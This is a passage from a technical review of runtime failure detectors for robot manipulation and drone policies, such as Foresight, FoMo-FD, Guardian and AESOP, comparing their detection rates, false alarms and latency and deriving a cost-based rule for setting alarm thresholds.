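Combining two signals with "and" offers some protection against a bad threshold, because the false-alarm guarantee holds as long as either threshold is valid. FIPER's entropy score doesn't involve a network trained on the calibration rollouts, so its threshold should be more reliable. With "or", one bad threshold is enough to cause constant false alarms.

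### Harmless novelty and failure

Römer and colleagues also tested whether their scores distinguish failures from harmless novelty. On average, both the novelty score and the entropy score were higher for failures in ordinary conditions than for successes in altered ones, as they should be. The novelty score separated these groups more clearly than the older novelty scores did, and the entropy score did so more clearly than the older action scores.

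A monitor's average scores can differ between successes and failures without making its alarms reliable, because the scores of many individual rollouts can overlap. With its best settings, the novelty score alone raised false alarms on 55% of successful rollouts across the five tasks. The monitor that measures distance from clusters of familiar features did so on 76%, even though its average scores for successes and failures were far apart.

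Sentinel's box-closing test gives stronger evidence that actions help identify harmless novelty. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the images were raised an alarm on all of those successes. The plan comparison raised one on only 7% of them and caught 99% of the failures.

More recently, researchers have looked for a single signal that makes this distinction. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign of failure for large pretrained policies. They train several copies of a policy that turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps, and at each step they measure how much the copies disagree about which way to move the chunk. If human demonstrators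 sometimes went left and sometimes right, all the copies can learn both options and still agree, whereas entropy would count the choice as uncertainty. Disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine what to do. The score's overall accuracy in detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also uses a single uncertainty score and follows FIPER's test procedure, with 20 calibration rollouts per task. On nine simulated tasks, it had an accuracy of 0.794 and a detection time of 0.474. FIPER averaged 0.78 and 0.30, but on different tasks and policies, so the figures don't show which monitor is better.

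## What do larger models add, and how much time do they take?

SAFE's small networks add less than a millisecond to each step because they reuse features the policy has already computed. Other monitors run their own large model, which either predicts how a scene should change or judges images as a chatbot would. These models can cover situations that small networks handle badly, but most take between 70 milliseconds and four seconds per judgement.

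### Predicting what should happen next

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out given actions. Suppose a gripper has closed on a mug and the next actions are meant to lift it by 10 cm. A world model trained on successful rollouts will predict that the mug rises with the gripper. If the camera then shows the mug still on the counter, the prediction error is large and can serve as a failure score. A monitor that checks only whether each image is familiar would miss this failure, because a mug on a counter looks ordinary.

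Prediction error can be measured only after the robot has acted. To get a warning beforehand, engineers can train a classifier on the predicted scene. In *ReAP*, the same network estimates the present risk from camera images and the future risk from predicted features of the scene after the proposed actions. The alarm sounds if either risk is too high.

The accuracy and timing figures in *ReAP* are enough to calculate detection and false-alarm rates. The table gives them for the VLA model OpenVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks, averaged over target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%. The detection times count a missed failure as 1.

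| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Normalised detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, present risk only | 70% | 21% | 0.45 |
| ReAP, predicted risk only | 76% | 23% | 0.41 |
| ReAP, either risk | 81% | 27% | 0.33 |
| SAFE-MLP | 49% | 12% | 0.64 |
| FIPER | 69% | 7% | 0.81 |

Using predicted risk instead of present risk caught slightly more failures, and caught them earlier, but raised slightly more false alarms. ReAP's advantage over FIPER is mostly speed, but it raised nearly four times as many false alarms. With another VLA, π0, the combined monitor caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms on about 5% of successes, while SAFE-MLP caught 84% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successes.

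### Foresight on long household tasks

Zhang and colleagues built their monitor, Foresight, on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model pretrained on internet video. They kept its image encoder, which has about a billion parameters, and trained a new predictor with 305 million parameters on robot rollouts. Each time the policy replans, the encoder processes eight camera frames. The predictor combines the result with the proposed action chunk to produce 1,408 numbers that summarise the expected scene. A small network then computes a failure score from all the summaries so far.

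History is important in long tasks. An object lying on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct once the robot has put it down. Foresight learns these differences from the final outcome of each rollout, without labels marking when a failure began.

The longest tests used four simulated household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, such as fetching two hot dogs from a refrigerator and cooking them in a microwave. In the table, "best rival" means whichever of five other monitors scored highest on that measure.

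| Benchmark | Average length of a success, in steps | Balanced accuracy, Foresight / best rival | ROC-AUC, Foresight / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

On BEHAVIOR-1K, Foresight led by 0.14 in balanced accuracy but by only 0.04 in ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from how well the chosen thresholds suited each monitor. The test shows that Foresight works on long tasks, but all four household tasks were also in the training data, so it doesn't show whether Foresight works on new ones.

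Zhang and colleagues don't report false alarms separately. Their balanced accuracy of 0.78 means that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 56 percentage points, so between 0 and 44% of successful rollouts could trigger false alarms. The target false-alarm rate was 20%, but they also trained the predictor on the calibration rollouts, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

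Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video-generating world model with two billion parameters, had a ROC-AUC of 0.84 on LIBERO-Long, compared with 0.89 for the smaller world model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that failure detection doesn't need the fine visual detail that such a large model predicts. The comparison was uneven, though, because they condensed each Cosmos prediction into only 16 numbers.

### Foresight on other policies

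Foresight uses only images and actions, so in principle it can monitor any policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small tabletop arm by training the detector on one policy's rollouts and applying it to another's.

| Training policy | Test policy | ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC when trained on the test policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
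| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The researchers attribute the lopsided result to π0.5's more varied behavior. If the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may miss the lion and fail. π0.5 may also miss the lion, but then pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained on ACT has no examples of such recoveries, so it may flag them as failures.

ACT's rollouts may also be easier to judge. ACT succeeded in about half its attempts at two tasks but in only 3 of 40 at the third, which involved a Lego box. If the ROC-AUC pools all three tasks, a detector that only recognised the Lego task would score about 0.70. Recognising the task would barely help on π0.5, whose success rates were nearly equal across its tasks. ACT's uneven success rates can't fully explain the 0.94, but they make ACT a weak test of transfer.

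In a simulated transfer test from π0-FAST to OpenVLA, Foresight had an ROC-AUC of 0.64 and a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a constant threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require an ROC-AUC of at least 0.80. Foresight's threshold changes during the rollout, so these changes must contribute a lot to the balanced accuracy, perhaps by flagging rollouts that run longer than a normal success.

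### Different scores from a world model

A world model doesn't need to be huge. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* adds a network with about 570,000 trainable parameters to a ready-made image encoder from Nvidia. The network learned from 83 successful runs in which a remote operator used a two-armed robot to handle cables in a data centre. It outputs a standard deviation for each part of its prediction. The failure score is the average of these standard deviations, which should be higher in situations unlike the training data.

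This score caught 95% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and raised false alarms on 12% of successes. Prediction error from the same network caught 88%, also with 12% false alarms. These figures are averages over 32 calibration splits, but the test set had only nine failures and seven successes. The reported lead of 3.8 percentage points over logpZO, the novelty score from FAIL-Detect, therefore equals a third of one failure. In one example the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, but it also rose during harmless attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data.

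Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) got very different results from these two scores in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, also learns only from successes. They ran tests on four surgical exercises, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Two were in simulation and two were on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue.

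FoMo-FD's world model learns to turn random noise into likely summaries of the camera image four steps ahead, given four recent images and the actions in between. The monitor runs this process backwards, from the image the camera actually recorded to the noise that would have produced it. As in logpZO, the failure score is the squared distance of that noise from the centre of the distribution, but logpZO doesn't take the actions into account.

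These are the results with a camera on the robot's wrist:

| Score | Failures caught (of 320) | Successes with a false alarm (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error, same world model | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Uncertainty, same world model | 4.1% | 0% |

Prediction error compares the outcome with a single prediction, so it is also high for outcomes that differ from the prediction but are equally normal. Uncertainty doesn't depend on the outcome, so it can stay low when the gripper drops a needle during a routine movement. The two results don't contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of 16 sampled predictions, whereas the cable study's network outputs it directly. The results show that the choice of score can matter more than the world model behind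 it.

*FoMo-FD* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 version of the surgical study, gives 96.6% detection with 1.3% false alarms. The version accepted in November has the figures in the table, with three more missed failures and one more false alarm. Four training runs with different random seeds averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms, which is a better guide to what another team should expect.

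The camera's position mattered much more than the random seed. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, FoMo-FD caught 46% of failures. The wrist-camera monitor caught 99% of the 230 failures that the researchers caused on purpose, for example by opening the gripper, and 88% of the 90 that occurred naturally. A new task would need its own demonstrations and 19 successful rollouts for calibration.

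### Tracking objects to save time

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed RC-NF, a smaller model for real-time use that scores objects' recent movements instead of predicting the next scene. A segmentation network outlines the relevant objects in each video frame, and RC-NF estimates how probable their movements are, given the robot's joint positions and the task. Less probable movements get a higher failure score. Processing one frame takes 87 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 50 to outline the objects.

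RC-NF learned from successful demonstrations of ten simulated tasks. The tests introduced three problems: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and a book placed in the wrong compartment. RC-NF's average ROC-AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.72 for FAIL-Detect. On the misplaced book, RC-NF scored 0.97, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.53, which is about chance. Those three were leading general models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

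The scores compare steps before the problem with steps after it, so a monitor could score well just because its output drifts upwards during a rollout. Zhou and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. RC-NF identifies each task by a fixed code that it learns in training, so it would need retraining for an eleventh task.

### Vision-language models as monitors

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model with eight billion parameters on more than 36,000 examples of robot successes and failures. Most of the failures were made automatically, by altering the robot's movements in simulation and, for recordings of real robots, mainly by changing the written instruction so that it no longer matched the video. The resulting model compares images from before and after each subtask to decide whether the robot completed it. It can also check a written plan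 before the robot starts.

Guardian has some of the best evidence of generality among these monitors. On three real-world benchmarks that were not in its training data, it judged subtasks with an accuracy of 0.86, 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.80, 0.77 and 0.79 for the general model GPT-4o. Variety in the training data was important. Training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy on one real benchmark from 0.75 to 0.66, but adding real recordings raised it to 0.85.

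Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per judgement if it writes out its reasoning first. A version trained on written reasoning that outputs only the answer takes 0.68 seconds and is 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate. Both versions judge a subtask after it has ended, which is useful for trying again but too late to prevent failures such as a dropped mug.

Retrying helped a lot when people disturbed the scene. On three real tasks, Guardian raised successes in disturbed attempts from 9 to 38 out of 60, and in undisturbed attempts from 34 to 44. The same vision-language model without the extra training lowered successes in undisturbed attempts from 34 to 28. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure, but it could also be due to chance.

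In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) aimed to judge a task while the robot was performing it. They first trained the image encoder of a four-billion-parameter model to predict future scenes from 25 hours of robot recordings, as a world model does. They then discarded the predictor and trained the rest to output directly the current phase of the task, the chance of failure and the chance that the task is complete. Each judgement uses eight recent time steps and takes 180 to 200 milliseconds.

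RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packed reels, and 11 of 12 in 40 simulated trials. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in any of the 80 trials, though the true rate could be nearly 4% per trial. All its test tasks were in its training data. It also needed a fair number of labelled examples. In a harder offline test, the area under its precision–recall curve for failures rose from 0.46 with 52 labelled training rollouts to 0.72 with 100.

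### Formal monitors on small computers

A formal monitor checks a written rule, such as "the arm must stay out of this region", so it doesn't need to learn what failure looks like. Its accuracy still depends on computing time, because the sensors are imprecise. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, September 2026) studied this trade-off on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with a simulated arm.

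Their monitor keeps track of every set of joint angles that is consistent with the readings so far. It represents them as a zonotope, a shape with a centre c and a list of error terms g:

{c + d₁g₁ + … + dₖgₖ, with every d between −1 and 1}

Each new reading adds error terms, so the monitor must regularly replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. The larger shape can't cause a missed violation, but it can cause a false alarm. For example, if the arm is 10 mm from the forbidden region and its position is uncertain by 8 mm, the exact shape stays clear of the region, but a simpler shape that extends 12 mm overlaps it and triggers a false alarm.

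Krsmanović and colleagues compared four standard ways of simplifying the shape. The best one, used alone, raised false alarms on 30% of safe checks. Choosing the best of the four at each step cut this to 1.96%, and searching five steps ahead cut it to 1.78%. The search could barely process ten readings a second, so the researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it. A single network had a false-alarm rate of 5.08%. Taking a vote among three networks, and running a short search when they disagreed, lowered the rate to 1.79% and was almost as fast as the simple methods.

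At ten checks a second, 1.79% would still mean about 640 false readings an hour. This counts only the false alarms that simplification adds, because the researchers compared each verdict with that of a monitor that keeps the full shape. Whatever policy controls the arm, the monitor cannot miss a violation of its rule as long as the sensor errors stay within their assumed limits. But it would not detect a dropped mug unless someone had written a rule for it.

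### Computing time and detection delay

Computing time is only part of the detection delay. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) measures this delay until the first alert that anyone can act on. Only the surgical study in the table reports such a delay. A dash means the study does not report that result.

| Monitor | Tested beyond its training data on | False alarms | Computing time per judgement | Delay from onset |
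|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight (Zhang and colleagues) | other policies | — | 184 ms (H200) | — |
| Cable monitor (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*) | failures, after training on successes only | 12% of successes | under 111 ms (H100) | — |
| FoMo-FD (Huang and colleagues) | failures, after training on successes only | 2.5% of successes | about 70 ms | 0.98 s |
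| RC-NF (Zhou and colleagues) | failures, after training on successes only | — | 87 ms (RTX 3090) | — |
| Guardian (Pacaud and colleagues) | new tasks and real robots | accuracy only | 0.68 s, or 4.3 s with reasoning (H100) | — |
| RoboMonitor (Ajith and colleagues) | — | none in 80 trials | 180–200 ms (RTX PRO 6000) | — |
| Formal monitor (Krsmanović and colleagues) | — | 1.8% of safe checks | about 10 ms (Raspberry Pi 5) | — |

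The processors in brackets differ greatly in power. The H100 and H200 are data-centre chips that few robots could carry, so a robot would have to run Foresight and Guardian more slowly on its own computer or send images over a network. Zhang and colleagues say that a main limitation of Foresight is the amount of computation it needs, which may rule out tasks that need fast reactions. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.37 m during one Foresight judgement and 8.6 m while Guardian generated its reasoning.

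Foresight also has to wait for the policy to replan. On the small tabletop arm, ACT replanned only 12 times in a rollout of about 1,150 steps. If the robot dropped an object just after a check, nearly a hundred steps would pass before the next check. At 50 steps a second, that wait would be about two seconds, roughly ten times the computing time.

*FoMo-FD* reports that its monitor produces about 14 scores a second, but its alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the onset of the failures it caught. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place. The simulated exercises ran at about a fifth of normal speed, which makes the average harder to interpret, but the delay on the real robot was also about 0.86 seconds. Instant computation would remove less than a tenth of that, because most of the delay is the time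 the failure takes to show up clearly in the images.

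## Can a fast alarm buy time for a slower check?

A large model that takes several seconds per judgement can't check every camera frame of a moving drone. A two-stage monitor checks the frames with a small model and runs the large one only after an alarm. The robot then has to stay safe until the large model finishes. AESOP, the two-stage drone monitor by Sinha and colleagues, includes a planner to keep the drone safe during that wait. All of AESOP's speed and accuracy figures date from 2024.

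### A fast comparison with normal scenes

AESOP's first stage uses an object detector to turn the camera image into text, such as "a soccer ball on the ground, a drone on the red box". A small language model then converts this text, along with a description of the robot and its task, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. AESOP compares the new embedding e with the embeddings e₁, …, e_N of scenes from normal operation. Its failure score is

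s(e) = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If the most similar stored scene has a similarity of 0.93, the score is −0.93. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar scenes instead of one.

To set the threshold, they score each stored scene against all the others, but not against itself, since it would match perfectly. The threshold is the smallest value with at least 95% of these scores at or below it. If the threshold is −0.95, the scene that scored −0.93 triggers an alarm. The 95% applies to single observations, so it doesn't limit false alarms per flight.

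After an alarm, the second stage sends the scene description to a large language model, which picks from a list of options such as landing in a field, landing in a parking lot or carrying on.

### Keeping both landing sites in reach

At every step, AESOP's planner computes a path to the drone's goal and a recovery path to each of several safe regions. Let u₀(k) be the control command k steps from now on the path to the goal, and uᵢ(k) the command on recovery path i. The planner requires

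uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) for every recovery path i

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for the first K steps and every pair i, j

The first condition means that the drone's next move towards its goal is also the first move of every recovery path. The second makes all the recovery paths identical for K steps, where K is an upper limit on the slow model's response time. When the alarm sounds, the drone switches to this shared path, which splits only after the slow model's answer is due.

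Suppose landing sites A and B are on a straight line, at 0 m and 10 m. The drone flies at up to 1 m/s, the slow model answers within 4 seconds, and the drone must reach a site within 10 seconds of the alarm. For simplicity, this example ignores the time needed to change speed and descend. If the answer takes the full 4 seconds, the drone has 6 seconds left and can fly at most 6 m. To still be able to reach either site, it must then be between the 4 m and 6 m marks.

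The alarm sounds at 5.5 m, while the drone is heading for B at full speed. If the drone carried on, it would be at 9.5 m when the answer came and could no longer reach A in time. The shared path lets it advance by at most 0.5 m, so it almost hovers. If the answer is "A", the drone can still reach A with no time to spare.

A slower model leaves the drone less choice about where to wait. If the model could take up to 5 seconds, the drone would have to wait exactly at the midpoint between the two sites. At 6 seconds, no point would be close enough to both, and the planner would have to give up one site before any alarm.

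Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within one step of the planning horizon (10 seconds in this example). The proof assumes that at least one recovery path exists at the start, that the drone moves as its model predicts, and that it can stay in each region indefinitely. It also assumes that the answer arrives within K. On their real drone, they made 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the answers, so about one in 20 could come too late for the guarantee. No answer came late in their flights, and they leave how to handle late answers to future work.

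### What the 2024 tests found

One fast check took 0.053 seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone, which allows nearly 20 checks a second. GPT-4, queried through the cloud and reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds, so Sinha and colleagues report a 357-fold speed-up. The real drone used GPT-3.5, which averaged 3.1 seconds, about 58 times as long as the fast check.

These speeds are for MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters. Mistral, with seven billion, was more accurate but took 0.32 seconds, or about three checks a second including object detection. The table compares them in simulated driving, where the anomalies included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. CLIP embeds the camera image without first describing it in text. For "new routes", the stored scenes came only from other roads.

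| Fast stage | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Detected, new routes | False alarms, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 69% | 5% | 55% | 11% |
| Mistral | 95% | 5% | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP | 86% | 5% | 99% | 57% |

All these rates are per image. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, detected 89% of anomalies with a 10% false alarm rate when it reasoned step by step. Mistral did better on familiar routes without writing out any reasoning, but both Mistral and MPNet received corrected lists of the objects in each scene. With the object detector's uncorrected lists, the best average accuracy was only 70%, partly because the detector often described real stop signs in the simulator as pictures of stop signs.

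The fast stage also did well on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi. It was right in 93% of cases with MPNet and 94% with Mistral, while GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right in 86%. The stored scenes covered nearly every normal object in that test, and a real operator could rarely collect such a complete set.

Sinha and colleagues tested the slow stage on its own, using both dangerous and harmless anomalies. The table shows how often each model chose a safety response.

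| Slow stage | Air taxi, dangerous | Air taxi, harmless | Warehouse robot, dangerous | Warehouse robot, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4 with reasoning dismissed 90% of the harmless air-taxi anomalies, but also 11% of the dangerous ones. The robot takes a fallback only if both stages call for one (an "and" rule). For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues set the fast stage to catch at least 90% of anomalies in a calibration set. If GPT-3.5 then acted on 82% of the dangerous anomalies it received, as in the air-taxi test, and the two stages' misses were independent, the drone would respond to about 74% of all dangerous anomalies.

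In one flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage. The drone slowed, GPT-3.5 classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. In another flight, a second drone was standing on the landing box, and GPT-3.5 chose the alternative site. These flights show that the system works on real hardware, but they were too few to estimate error rates.

The planner made the largest difference. In 500 simulated emergencies, AESOP always reached the landing site that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept recovery paths ready but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The test didn't measure whether the model's choice was right. AESOP also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds and planned only four seconds ahead, so it couldn't have waited the 18.9 seconds that GPT-4 took with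 step-by-step reasoning.

The fast stage also works only when the problem can be described in words. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) applied it to a robotic crane and found that the embeddings barely differed between sets of raw joint readings. The researchers had to convert joint speeds into phrases from "very slow" to "very fast" before embedding them, which discards most of the detail.

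### Preparing the fallback in advance

AESOP needs engineers to define the safe regions by hand, and its recovery paths ignore dangers such as a fire along the way. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which does its slow reasoning before the alarm. While a FORTRESS drone flies normally, a vision-language model uses a description such as "empty flat roofs" to mark possible landing places in the camera image. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

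FORTRESS then embeds each danger φ and every description in a collection of safe scenes. The distance between a description e and a danger is

d(e, φ) = 1 − (e · φ) / (‖e‖ ‖φ‖)

For each danger, it sets a threshold Δ so that at least a chosen share of the safe descriptions, such as 99%, are at least Δ away. A place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to any danger than that danger's Δ. In a test with a four-legged robot on a building site, "person" and "ladder" each counted as safe, but "person on a ladder" was too close to "worker injury". Ten dangers that each exclude up to 1% of safe places could together exclude up to 10%.

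Before an alarm, the drone's small computer marks landing places in 5.8 seconds, lists dangers in 4 to 16 seconds depending on the model, and sets the thresholds in 4 to 5 seconds. After an alarm, each safety check takes 0.011 seconds and planning a path takes 1.28 seconds, so the drone still waits more than a second, but less than half as long as the wait for GPT-3.5 in AESOP.

Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS classified dangers more accurately than reasoning models that answered on the spot. This depended on choosing the best embedding model for each setting, as these balanced accuracies show:

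| Method | Boats (written scenes) | Cars (written scenes) | Four-legged robot (real) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

An engineer using one embedding model for all three settings would gain little or no accuracy over o3-mini. The speed gain is much clearer, since o3-mini took 3.2 seconds per answer, nearly 300 times as long as a FORTRESS check.

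In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, every roof had something unsafe on it. A planner based on AESOP avoided obstacles but not other dangers, and it sent the drone close to a rooftop party. Another planner kept away from every detected object and often found no path.

FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and has no second stage to dismiss harmless anomalies, so a false alarm could end the flight. It draws its landing places and its list of dangers from the earlier part of the flight. It rechecks the route with an object detector and can replan, but it may miss a danger unlike anything on its list.

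### Slow models in 2026

Running a lightweight check first can speed up detection as well as save computation. *On-Device Robotic Planning* (2026) compared this approach with full reasoning at fixed intervals. The lightweight check made detection of manipulation failures 2.21 times faster on average, because the system no longer had to wait for the next scheduled check.

The slow check now takes between half a second and 90 seconds. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model compressed to answer in about 0.5 seconds, roughly 50 times faster than the original on the same hardware. A different compression method cut the detection rate to 10.6%, so engineers need to retest accuracy each time they compress a model.

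*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to reason about whether a car reacted correctly to an unusual scene. On generated videos, the model detected 77% of wrong reactions and raised false alarms on 12% of correct ones. The median time per video was 46.9 seconds on an H200, with six videos processed at once. At 30 miles per hour, a car would travel about 7 m during the half-second check and 630 m during the slower one.

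A lunar rover has more time for a slower check. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a reasoning model took a median of 18.5 seconds to answer a question about a camera image. But the researchers stopped the mission clock during every query, so their results don't show how the delay would affect a mission.

A slow answer may also be out of date when it arrives. AESOP's slow stage works from the scene as it was when the alarm sounded, so nothing that appears during the wait affects its choice. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a study of urban navigation, weights advice that is Δt seconds old by exp(−Δt/τ). With τ at 3 seconds, advice that took 4.3 seconds would keep 24% of its weight. This weighting slightly worsened navigation in a simulation where the right answer never changed. The researchers recommend it as a precaution on real streets, where the answer can change.

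### When a robot can wait

With AESOP, a false alarm slows the drone for a few seconds instead of making it abandon its delivery, but false alarms still can't be too frequent. AESOP can run its whole cycle about ten times a second. If 5% of normal observations independently triggered an alarm, the drone would fly normally for an average of 2 seconds and then wait 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5, so it would spend about 60% of its time waiting. If false alarms clustered so that a new wait began only after a minute of normal flight, it would spend about 5% of its time waiting. A harmless object that stays in view can also trigger one query after another, because AESOP doesn't store earlier verdicts. Sinha and colleagues suggest adding a memory of them.

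The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits, and stopping isn't always safe. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, studied a simulated robot in a corridor with four pedestrians. A language model on a Jetson AGX Orin took 26 to 92 seconds to interpret a sign or a delivery request. The robot calculates the latest moment at which it can start braking and still stay clear of walls and the pedestrians' predicted positions, whereas AESOP assumes a maximum response time. The robot follows its old plan until that moment and brakes if it has no checked new plan.

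In one test, this reduced late arrivals by 64% compared with braking immediately. The robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23% of the main simulated missions and 32% of those with the language model running live, pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. Iqbal had programmed the pedestrians never to give way, so real people would probably walk into it less often.

Drones and boats have to keep correcting their position to stay in one place. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a drone whose position error built up as it hovered for more than 31 seconds, waiting for a large model to answer. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that stopping a boat can add to the danger, for example near a fire. They adapted AESOP's fast alarm for a small harbour vessel. After an alarm, a vision-language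 model chooses between holding position and following one of up to 15 short paths that stay on open water. The boat carries out that choice until a human operator takes over, which can take more than 20 seconds. If the model doesn't answer in time, the boat holds its position.

If the slow stage runs only after an alarm, it cannot catch failures that the fast stage misses. On new driving routes, MPNet missed 45% of the images that contained an anomaly. A later image may still trigger the alarm, but a failure in familiar surroundings might never trigger it. Engineers can lower the alarm threshold to catch more failures, though this means more waiting. They can also run the slow model on a schedule, as well as after alarms.

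If the robot has no safe way to hold, the lead time must cover both the slow model's check and the fallback. The mobile robot in the earlier braking example needed 0.8 seconds of warning, so a half-second check would raise that to 1.3 seconds. A falling robot can't pause, and the Unitree G1's fall monitor gives an average warning of 0.41 seconds, which is shorter than the check alone. When an arm hits a person, the first impact can be over in 10 milliseconds. In both cases the fast alarm has to trigger the fallback directly, though a slow model could still help decide afterwards whether the robot should resume work.

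## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on how bad an unnecessary stop would be, how bad a failure would be and how much of the failure's damage an alarm can still prevent. Two equally accurate monitors may therefore need very different thresholds, for example if one is used on an arm carrying a mug and the other on a drone flying over a crowd.

### A rule based on costs

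Let p be the probability that the robot will fail if it carries on. Stopping costs C, whether or not the robot would have failed. A failure costs L, and an alarm now would avert a fraction e of that loss. The expected cost of carrying on is pL. The expected cost of stopping is C plus the part of the loss that the alarm comes too late to avert, p(1 − e)L. Stopping is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

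which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

Suppose a stop costs $5 and an alarm averts 70% of the loss from a failure. If a failure costs $5,000, the robot should stop once the probability of failure exceeds 5/3,500, or 0.14%. If a failure costs $10, the threshold is 5/7, or 71%. If a failure costs less than about $7, the robot should never stop, because the stop costs more than it saves even when failure is certain.

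The threshold also determines how many false alarms are worth accepting. When the probability of failure is 0.14%, about 699 of every 700 alarms are false, and the one true alarm saves just enough to offset the losses from the false ones. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would raise these false alarms.

The fraction e usually shrinks as the failure gets closer. If an alarm can avert only 7% of a loss of 5,000, the threshold rises to 1.4%. Once an alarm can no longer prevent any damage, e is zero and a stop is not worth its cost, however likely the failure is.

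A robot needs two thresholds if it has two responses, one more disruptive than the other. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100. Slowing down causes a loss of 0.5 and averts 30% of the loss from failure, while stopping causes a loss of 5 and averts 70%. Slowing down is better than doing nothing once the probability of failure, p, exceeds 0.5/30, or 1.7%. Stopping adds a loss of 4.5 compared with slowing down but averts another 40 if the robot would have failed, so it becomes the better choice once p exceeds 4.5/40, or 11%.

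### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but a monitor can also wait for more evidence. Suppose the probability of failure is 10%, a failure causes a loss of 100, a stop causes a loss of 5, and an alarm now would avert 70% of the loss from failure. The threshold is 7.1%, so the rule calls for an alarm. The expected loss is 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 for stopping now and 10 for carrying on to the end.

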